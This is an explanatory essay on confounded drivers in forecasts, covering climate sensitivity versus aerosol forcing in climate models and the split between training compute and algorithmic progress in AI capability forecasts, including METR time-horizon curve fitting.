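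The table below also assumes, for illustration, that everything except aerosols contributes 2.7 watts per square metre. The last column gives the eventual warming if aerosols disappear and the other contributions stay at 2.7.

| Climate sensitivity | Total forcing required | Aerosol forcing required | Eventual warming without aerosols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 °C |
| 3.0 °C | 1.6 | −1.1 | 2.2 °C |
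| 4.5 °C | 1.3 | −1.4 | 3.3 °C |

All three rows match the same past warming and ocean heat uptake, but their forecasts differ by a factor of three. As in the two-driver example, the difference matters most if one driver changes without the other, which here would happen if the air became cleaner while greenhouse gases remained.

#### How strong the compensation was

Knutti examined the next collection of climate models, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used in its 2007 report. The correlation between sensitivity and total forcing was about −0.5, similar to that in Kiehl's older set, so differences in forcing accounted for only about a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in sensitivity. The models' sensitivity was not correlated with how readily their oceans absorbed heat.

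But the correlation is unlikely to be an accident. Knutti thinks modellers probably chose some forcing data and equations partly because the results agreed with observations. Modellers had room for such choices, since only 7 of the 23 models included the effect of aerosols on cloud brightness, and only 5 included a second effect on clouds.

Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, re-examined the balance between forcing and response in simulations of the twentieth century and concluded that the multi-model average probably underestimates the strength of climate feedbacks over the full century. Simulations can therefore match the temperature record well even when their response is wrong.

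Some modellers have since openly tuned their models to the warming record. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) lowered the sensitivity of a German climate model, MPI-ESM1.2, to improve its match with observed warming. The tuning may well make the model's projections better, but the match is no longer an independent test of the model.

### Does the compensation discredit the projections?

Critics of climate models saw Kiehl's result as a serious admission. *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on the sceptical blog Climate Audit, quotes the climate scientist Eduardo Zorita, who took the result to mean that modellers had chosen the forcings to fit the observed temperatures. The post suggests that the models may reflect little more than their makers' assumptions, but adds that this does not make a doubling of carbon dioxide harmless. Schwartz and colleagues, whom Knutti quotes, argued that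 the narrow range of simulated past temperatures gives a false sense of certainty.

Knutti agrees that the match is not an independent verification, but he argues that it is still a useful constraint. If modellers keep only the settings that fit past warming, they should expect sensitivity and forcing to be correlated. They can then run each setting forward to see how much the forecasts differ.

He tested how much the correlation affects forecasts by running a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol forcings. He then selected groups of runs in which the two were uncorrelated, weakly correlated or strongly correlated. A correlation of −0.5 reduced the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20 per cent and left the average almost unchanged. A correlation of −0.8 reduced the spread by more than half in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, but had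 little effect by 2100. By then, greenhouse gas forcing in his scenario was much larger than aerosol forcing, so an error in the aerosol forcing mattered less.

The compensation in the actual models therefore made the range of projections somewhat too narrow, but it did not cause the projected warming. The missing effects of aerosols on clouds are a larger concern. In Knutti's simulations, lowering the total forcing by 0.5 watts per square metre created a mismatch with past warming, and lowering it by 1 watt per square metre cut the simulated warming to about half of what occurred. To compensate for the 0.5-watt reduction, the average climate sensitivity would have to rise from 3.2 °C to at least 5.2 °C, which would mean much more long-term warming. Knutti thought it more likely that the total effect of aerosols was smaller than in most aerosol models.

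Evidence that humans caused the warming depends less on the size of the simulated response. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that detection studies compare patterns of change across space and time and rescale each simulated pattern to fit the observations. If a model responds twice as strongly to greenhouse gases as the real climate, the fit halves its simulated greenhouse gas pattern. An error in the size of the forcing or response should therefore not affect the result, as long as the pattern is right. Knutti adds that natural causes do not explain the observed patterns even when researchers increase the simulated response to those causes.

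### Scoring old projections twice

Climate projections published decades ago can be tested against later observations, which they could not have been tuned to match. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observations from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

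They scored each projection in two ways. The first compares the projected and observed rates of warming. The second compares the warming per unit of forcing, which they express as an implied transient climate response:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing from human activity.

This is roughly the warming at the time when carbon dioxide has doubled, while the oceans are still warming. The second score matters because a projection combines a response to forcing with a forecast of that forcing. McKitrick (2020) uses the same division in his critique of the study. Future forcing depends on emissions, which climate physics can't predict. A projection can therefore fail because it assumed the wrong emissions, or succeed because two errors cancel.

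Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent interval for the difference between them included zero. By this standard, 10 of the 17 projections passed on temperature and 14 passed on implied response. Nine passed both tests, five passed only on implied response, one passed only on temperature, and two failed both.

They also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative score means that the projection did worse than assuming no change in temperature. Four of the projections show what the second test adds:

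| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied response | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Response too strong, forcing low |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 | Response on the high side, forcing low |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 | Forcing rose too fast |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Forcing rose too fast |

A backtest on temperature alone would have ranked Mitchell's projection second among the 17, because two of its errors offset each other. In this projection, as in several others from the 1970s, the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, which leaves out the delay caused by the oceans and makes the response too strong. The projection also included only carbon dioxide, so its forcing was low.

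Scenario B shows the opposite. Hansen and colleagues considered it the most plausible of their three scenarios, but it overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21 per cent too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

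The rise from 10 passes on temperature to 14 on implied response overstates how much better the models did, because the average skill score was 0.69 on both tests. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, so some projections have much wider error ranges on implied response and can pass more easily. Manabe's skill score, for example, could lie anywhere from 0.57 to 0.99 on temperature, but from −0.11 to 0.94 on implied response.

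The second test also can't fully remove the trade-off with aerosols, because the observed forcing includes an estimate of their effect. If the climate warmed by 0.9 °C while forcing rose by 1.8 watts per square metre, the implied response is 1.9 °C. If stronger aerosol cooling means forcing rose by only 1.4 watts per square metre, the implied response is 2.4 °C.

The implied response can also mislead when forcing stops rising. In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing was roughly constant after 2000, but warming continues for a while after forcing levels off because the planet is still responding to the earlier increase. Dividing this warming by little or no extra forcing makes the response look too strong. The scenario's skill on implied response was only 0.28, although it came from the same model as Scenario B.

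*Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in the IPCC's 2021 report, shows both comparisons for some of the projections. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons", but added that climate sensitivity remains uncertain. The results support that conclusion for warming over several decades but are weaker evidence about the eventual warming.

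#### Evidence from outside the warming record

The energy balance shows why. In Knutti's figures, the oceans absorb about 1 watt per square metre for each degree of warming. If this ratio holds, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled is 3.7 / (3.7/*S* + 1), where *S* is the climate sensitivity. That gives 1.7 °C for a sensitivity of 3 °C and 2.3 °C for a sensitivity of 6 °C, so doubling the sensitivity raises the warming at that point by only 38 per cent. A modest error in the observed forcing could hide this difference. In a 2008 review, Knutti and Hegerl found that the lower limit of climate sensitivity was well constrained but the upper limit was harder to establish.

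Scientists therefore also estimate climate sensitivity from past climates, such as the last ice age, and from direct studies of how clouds and water vapour respond to warming. These estimates have their own uncertainties, but errors in estimating twentieth-century aerosols do not affect them. The IPCC's 2021 assessment combined them with the record of recent warming and put the likely range of sensitivity at 2.5 to 4 °C.

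That range excludes the first and last rows of the earlier table. It leaves a total forcing that matches past warming of about 1.3 to 1.7 watts per square metre, and an eventual warming without aerosols of 1.8 to 2.9 °C. The independent evidence halves the spread of the warming forecast, from 2.2 °C to 1.1 °C, even though every sensitivity in the table matches the past equally well.

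## Separating computing power from better algorithms in AI forecasts

AI forecasts have a trade-off similar to the one between forcing and climate sensitivity. A new AI model can be better because its developer used more computing power to train it or used computing power more efficiently, with a better design, better data or a better training method. Forecasters often combine the two into effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Three times the computing power and twice the efficiency give six times the effective compute.

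If *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *Y* is a measure of capability, a common assumption is

log *Y* = constant + γ(log *A* + log *C*),

where γ is the slope that converts effective compute into capability. As in the two-driver example, past capability reveals only the product *AC*. Most developers keep *C* secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Training compute has also grown fairly steadily, which makes its effect hard to distinguish from that of any other steady improvement.

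*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At 50 per cent success, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The paper compares models of different sizes within the same family to estimate γ, the exponent relating time horizon to effective compute, at 0.454. This implies that effective compute grew by about 3.3^(1/0.454), or 14-fold, a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, better algorithms account for the other 3.5-fold.

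The 95 per cent interval for that last figure runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The estimates also depend heavily on the slope, γ. A slope of 0.6 would cut the growth in effective compute to 7.3-fold a year and the part due to algorithms to 1.8-fold. The record therefore determines the total growth in effective compute better than its split between computing power and algorithms, but even the total can't be determined unless the slope is known.

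### Two old forecasts, graded by component

Two well-known forecasts from the early 2020s relied on effective compute. In *Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities. One was based on the human brain, and another on all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Cotra then projected when effective compute would reach those levels. Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) added the effect of AI on AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the two forecasts' median dates for artificial general intelligence as 2053 and 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast, gives them as 2050 and 2040.

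In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with the research group Epoch AI's estimates from 2020–2025 data. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the results apply to Cotra's forecast too. Both forecasts were close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. Both left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch's estimate is 200 per cent, or a tripling each year.

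In the forecasts, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, which leaves 3.6 / 1.3 = 2.8-fold for computing power. Epoch's estimate for computing power alone is also 3.6-fold, which gives about 10.7-fold for effective compute once better algorithms are included. The table shows how much each correction matters if effective compute must grow by a factor of 10^12, the figure Astral Codex Ten mentions.

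| Inputs | Growth of effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both as the forecasts assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

These figures are rough, because the real forecasts averaged over many possible requirements. But the full models behave similarly. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030. The AI Futures Project reports medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s after a similar update.

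Both growth errors made forecast progress too slow, so they did not offset each other, unlike the errors in Mitchell's 1970 climate projection. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's highest and lowest guesses about the requirement did roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible guess would barely change the result.

Cotra's error in estimating algorithmic progress began with the choice of evidence, mainly a study by Hernandez and Brown of image classifiers. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 68 per cent a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on general ability. Even without that adjustment, the rate would have been far below threefold a year. Cotra described algorithmic progress as the least researched of the model's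 four main components, yet the forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical median. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had criticised the model for treating such inputs as single values instead of distributions.

These grades are less reliable than those for old climate projections, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Epoch's threefold figure is itself an estimate, so the report card compares an older estimate with a newer one. It is still fairly safe to say that 30 per cent was too low, since even the lower estimates discussed below are near twofold. The 2030 date is less certain, because it also depends on how much effective compute human-level AI requires, and faster growth in the inputs does not test that part of the model.

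### Estimating the split from published models

Researchers usually separate the effects of compute and better algorithms by running a regression across many models. If large and small models appear in the same year, the differences between them show the effect of extra compute, and any improvement over time at a given level of compute counts as algorithmic progress.

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their starting point was the equation

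*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β,

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters inside the AI model, *D* the amount of training text and *E* the loss that no model can avoid. They then let algorithmic progress act like a growing multiplier on *N* and *D*. A model from year *t* performs as if it had *N*e^(*pt*) parameters and *D*e^(*qt*) words of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so efficiency grows at the rate *p* + *q*.

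They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to more compute and the rest to algorithms. The cumulative figures fit this split reasonably well. Efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, or 4.3 powers of ten, while compute rose by about seven powers of ten, so algorithms supplied 38 per cent of the combined powers of ten.

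#### How the regression can go wrong

A regression like this can confuse the effects of compute and algorithms if published models are not a representative sample. Suppose groups with little compute publish only when their methods are unusually efficient. Small models will then look almost as good as large ones, so the regression will underestimate the effect of compute and attribute too much of the trend to algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a critique by Whitfill arguing that correcting for such biases may cut the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by about a factor of ten. Over eleven years, that would reduce annual growth from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold.

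Errors in the compute estimates have a similar effect, even if they are random. Let *a* and *c* be the true growth rates of efficiency and compute, in natural logarithms. Suppose only a share *r* of the scatter in estimated compute around its trend is real, and the rest is estimation error. The regression then underestimates the slope by the factor *r*, and its estimate of algorithmic growth tends towards

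[*a* + (1 − *r*)*c*] / *r*.

If algorithms really improve threefold a year, compute grows 3.6-fold a year and *r* is 0.8, the regression estimate of algorithmic improvement is 5.4-fold a year. The bias is large because the slope can be estimated only from the scatter around the steady trend in compute, and that scatter contains the errors.

#### Combining many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) replaces loss with a broader measure of ability. Any single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. The paper places models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

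expected score = σ[*k*(capability − difficulty)],

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that overlap with both. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the scores unchanged, so the researchers have to fix a reference point.

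The first step uses neither dates nor compute, so it does not build any trend into the capability scores. The second step relates those scores to training compute and gives an estimate that efficiency improved about sixfold a year, which the paper describes as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. This estimate still depends on outside estimates of training compute, a weakness it shares with the 2024 regression.

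### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

Regressions of this kind usually assume that a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models and removing recent improvements, individually and in combination. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to only about 76-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier regression.

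They attribute most of the gap to scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, beat the LSTM by a wider margin as training runs grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

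The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change it considerably. The experiments support the claim that the advantage grows with scale better than they support an estimate of how large it becomes.

If a newer algorithm's advantage over an older one grows with compute, some of the algorithmic progress that regressions estimate actually results from rising compute. Suppose the advantage is proportional to *C*^δ, where *C* is compute. The newer algorithm's measured efficiency then grows at δ times the growth rate of compute, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers, all using the same improved design, would appear to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers,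 their advantage would stay at twofold. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the 63 per cent implies that δ is 0.35. If compute grew only about twofold a year, half the logarithmic rate, the apparent gain would fall to 28 per cent.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) responds that how much scale dependence adds to estimates of progress depends on how people measure it. AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, so it adds little to their estimates. A company that tests this quarter's method against last quarter's at the same scale doesn't count the growing advantage over LSTMs. This is a good reason to prefer such internal measurements, but Davidson's figures are invented for illustration, and Davidson asks companies to publish real ones.

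Most estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In small training runs, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

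| Estimate | What it measures | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large training runs relative to LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small training runs on easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |

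The estimates cover different periods, scales and kinds of ability, so averaging them would not give a better answer. A forecaster should choose the estimate that most closely matches the quantity being forecast. For the capabilities of the largest models, that favours the second and third rows, though these also depend most on outsiders' estimates of training compute.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about its training compute

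Those beliefs now look doubtful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated on the company's behalf that public estimates of its models' training compute have typically been too high. He added that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

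How the overestimates affect the split between compute and algorithms depends on how they changed over time. As an example, we can use Epoch's figures of 3.6-fold for compute and threefold for algorithms, and assume that the growth of effective compute is right.

| Error in the compute estimates | Compute per year | Algorithms per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Always three times too high | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
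| Correct in 2023, three times too high by 2026 | 2.5-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Three times too high in 2023, correct by 2026 | 5.2-fold | 2.1-fold |

A constant error changes the level of efficiency but not its growth. If the overestimates have grown, however, some of the apparent growth in compute was really algorithmic progress. Algorithms would account for more than half of the total if efficiency grew by more than √10.8, or 3.3-fold, a year, which requires the overestimate to widen by only about 10 per cent annually.

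Kaplan's claim that algorithms have dominated suggests that the overestimates did grow, at least for Anthropic. But an upper limit on the compute of recent models does not show how fast compute grew, and other companies may differ from Anthropic. Outsiders would need figures for a series of models over several years to estimate the split between compute and algorithms properly.

#### Gains after the first stage of training

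Kaplan's article also contains evidence of a driver that neither the amount of pretraining compute nor the efficiency of pretraining captures. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the pretraining losses that the companies disclosed, alongside scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

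| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

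A regression on loss, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, would miss these gains. A regression on benchmark scores would include them and probably attribute them to algorithms, although reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute of its own. This may be one reason *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a higher figure.

Developers do not always separate the effects of computing power and better algorithms either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work. It does not say how much research and compute each contributed.

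### Forecasting a slowdown in compute

The split can matter a great deal if compute slows, which may happen because chips, energy and money are limited.

Whitfill and colleagues tried to forecast this case. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute *X*, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *X*^λ.

Here λ is how much progress extra experiments bring, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *X*^λ / *A*^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

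growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *X*.

If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, a slowdown in compute growth affects both *C* and *A*. Halving the growth rate of compute then also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. A time horizon of one month at 50 per cent success would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent success, the delay would be seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

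#### How much the assumed split matters

This forecast does not use the split between compute and algorithms. It multiplies the future growth of compute by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth, and that ratio is the same whichever contributed more. The split matters only if some algorithmic progress would continue without more compute.

Let *s* be the share of past growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, that came from training compute. Let *k* be the share of algorithmic growth that depends on compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, progress continues at

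1 − ½[*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)]

times its old speed. The table applies this to a milestone that was four years away on the old trend. All three rows imply about the same past growth in effective compute.

| Past growth per year | All algorithmic growth depends on compute | Half does | None does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 3.6-fold, algorithms 3.0-fold | 8.0 years | 6.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Compute 2.5-fold, algorithms 4.3-fold | 8.0 years | 6.1 years | 5.0 years |
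| Compute 1.8-fold, algorithms 6.0-fold | 8.0 years | 5.8 years | 4.6 years |

The assumption about *k* changes the answer more than the split does. Even if Kaplan's figures show that algorithms matter more than outsiders thought, they imply a shorter delay only if algorithmic progress can continue without more compute. Kaplan does not claim that it can, and describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

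#### Testing the link between algorithms and compute

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while training compute varies. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in each family. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within groups across 30 data points, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks instead of measured directly.

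This is reasonable support for a constant slope, but it is not evidence about *k*, because the comparison does not involve experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not favour their model over others with a constant slope. The historical record does not help much either, because OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, as one would expect whether algorithms depended on compute completely or not at all.

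They also considered what happens if researchers' labour contributes to progress alongside experiments. Using an estimate that labour counts about twice as much as compute in producing new algorithms, they found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But this calculation seems to leave out some algorithmic progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff numbers 1.6-fold, it implies that algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, while the same paper estimates 3.5-fold from the time-horizon data. If the missing part does not depend on compute, the slowdown would be about 34 per cent. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to this assumption than their check suggests. The check also leaves out research done by AI itself, which could raise the supply of labour even while compute slows.

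Research on scale-dependent algorithms offers some support for a high *k*, but by a different mechanism. In the slowdown model, less compute means fewer experiments and so fewer discoveries. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, less compute also means smaller benefits from discoveries already made. A company that protected its experiments but kept its training runs at a constant size would avoid the first loss but not the second.

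The slope may not be constant either. A curve with diminishing returns to compute fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. When Whitfill and colleagues used it, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven. Progress has also been less steady than the model assumes. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A ratio calculated over 2018 to 2025 mixes the slower rate with the faster one.

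A better test would use a company whose training compute and experimental compute grew at different rates. Whitfill and colleagues use about 0.95 for λ/β. If training compute stopped growing while experimental compute kept growing at the same rate, their equations predict that the growth rate of the time horizon would fall to 0.95 / 1.95, or about half, of its previous level. Anthropic may have come close to these conditions, since several of its leading models used fewer than 10^26 operations while the company ran many experiments. If its training compute did level off and the growth of its models' time horizons did not slow, then either the equations give too little weight to algorithms or something other than experimental compute was improving the algorithms. Checking this would require annual figures for both kinds of compute, which Anthropic has not published.

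## Choosing a growth curve for the length of tasks AI can do

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of a slowdown assumes that time horizons grow exponentially as long as their inputs do. Other forecasters use curves that bend upwards or level off, and most of these fit the measurements so far about as well. A good fit is therefore not enough to choose the curve's shape, just as it is not enough to choose parameter values.

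### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR tests AI models on about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. The length of a task is the time skilled people needed to finish it, or a researcher's estimate if nobody finished it under timed conditions. Each AI model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR describes the logistic curve it fits to each AI model's results, which is equivalent to

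probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task. The fitted value *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, because the probability is one half when *t* = *h*. The other fitted value, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is four hours, the 80 per cent horizon is one hour when β is 1, but only 15 minutes when β is 0.5.

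METR then plots the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time was about seven months in the original data, which began in 2019. It is about four months for recent models on Time Horizon 1.1, the larger task set that METR adopted in January 2026. The assumption of exponential growth comes only from fitting this straight line. The logistic curves describe how success depends on task length, so they don't imply that progress over time will follow an S-curve.

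### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

An S-curve starts almost exactly like an exponential and slows as it approaches its ceiling. If *E* is the value of the exponential and *K* is the ceiling, the value of the S-curve is *E* / (1 + *E*/*K*).

| Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | Gap between the S-curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.90 | 9.99 | 0.9% |
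| 100 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 | 82% |

When the exponential reaches 10, two S-curves whose ceilings differ tenfold are less than 1 per cent apart. METR noted in January 2026 that its error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction. The two S-curves don't differ by that much until the exponential reaches 1,250, when the lower curve is already past half its ceiling. Growing from 10 to 1,250 takes seven doublings, or about two and a half years at 4.3 months each.

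Combining results from many AI models would reveal the slowdown only slightly earlier. An S-curve's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 10 per cent lower than at the start.

### Four shapes fitted to the same results

A Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared several shapes directly. It replaced METR's two stages with one model adapted from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount, since two tasks of the same length can be very unequal. Ability then follows one of four paths over time:

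- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon
- a quadratic, which means accelerating growth
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down (the data favoured speeding up)
- a saturating curve, which levels off

The author compared the four growth curves with a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a fitted curve gives to each result when that result is left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which the author treats as a tie. A 6-point difference would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 400 if the scores were exact, but each has its own sampling error. The score is also a poor test of forecasting, because the fit used to predict an earlier AI model's result still includes results from later models.

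The forecasts differ much more than the scores do. The table gives the mean date at which the 50 per cent horizon reaches each task length, with 95 per cent intervals. The longer length, 125 years, is a threshold associated with fully automated coding in the AI Futures Model of December 2025.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
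| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. The linear curve takes 46 months to complete them, at 4.3 months each, while the quadratic takes 25 months, at an average of 2.4 months each. The gap between the two forecasts therefore grows from 10 months at the first threshold to 31 at the second. Each interval is valid only if its curve has the right shape, so someone with no preference among the three rising curves must allow for a range of more than five years, before considering the saturating curve.

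The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior.

All these intervals are probably too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exact.

#### A dispute about 80 per cent success

The reanalysis also found that the time horizon depends on what "80 per cent success" means. An AI model might succeed 80 per cent of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task drawn at random from those of that length. The second requirement is harder to meet because very difficult tasks pull down the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the linear model gave a horizon of 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

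METR researchers replied that their own method is closer to the random-task definition, and the author accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the 0.8-minute figure is so low because the reanalysis pools timed tasks with tasks whose length someone only estimated. Errors in those estimates then look like real differences in difficulty. The definition affects the forecasts less than the shape of the growth curve does. Switching to random tasks delays the 80 per cent dates by 10 to 20 months, whereas switching from the quadratic to the linear curve delays the 125-year date for random tasks by 44 months.

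### Whether older AI models narrow the choice

The main fit used only Time Horizon 1.1, which covers few early models. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for that version and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because including them would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A METR researcher objected that measurements go back to 2019 and that most of the curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. The researcher expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period.

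The author then refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points, so adding the older results did not show which curve was best. It did reveal a kink around the start of the newer data, which any single smooth curve fits poorly.

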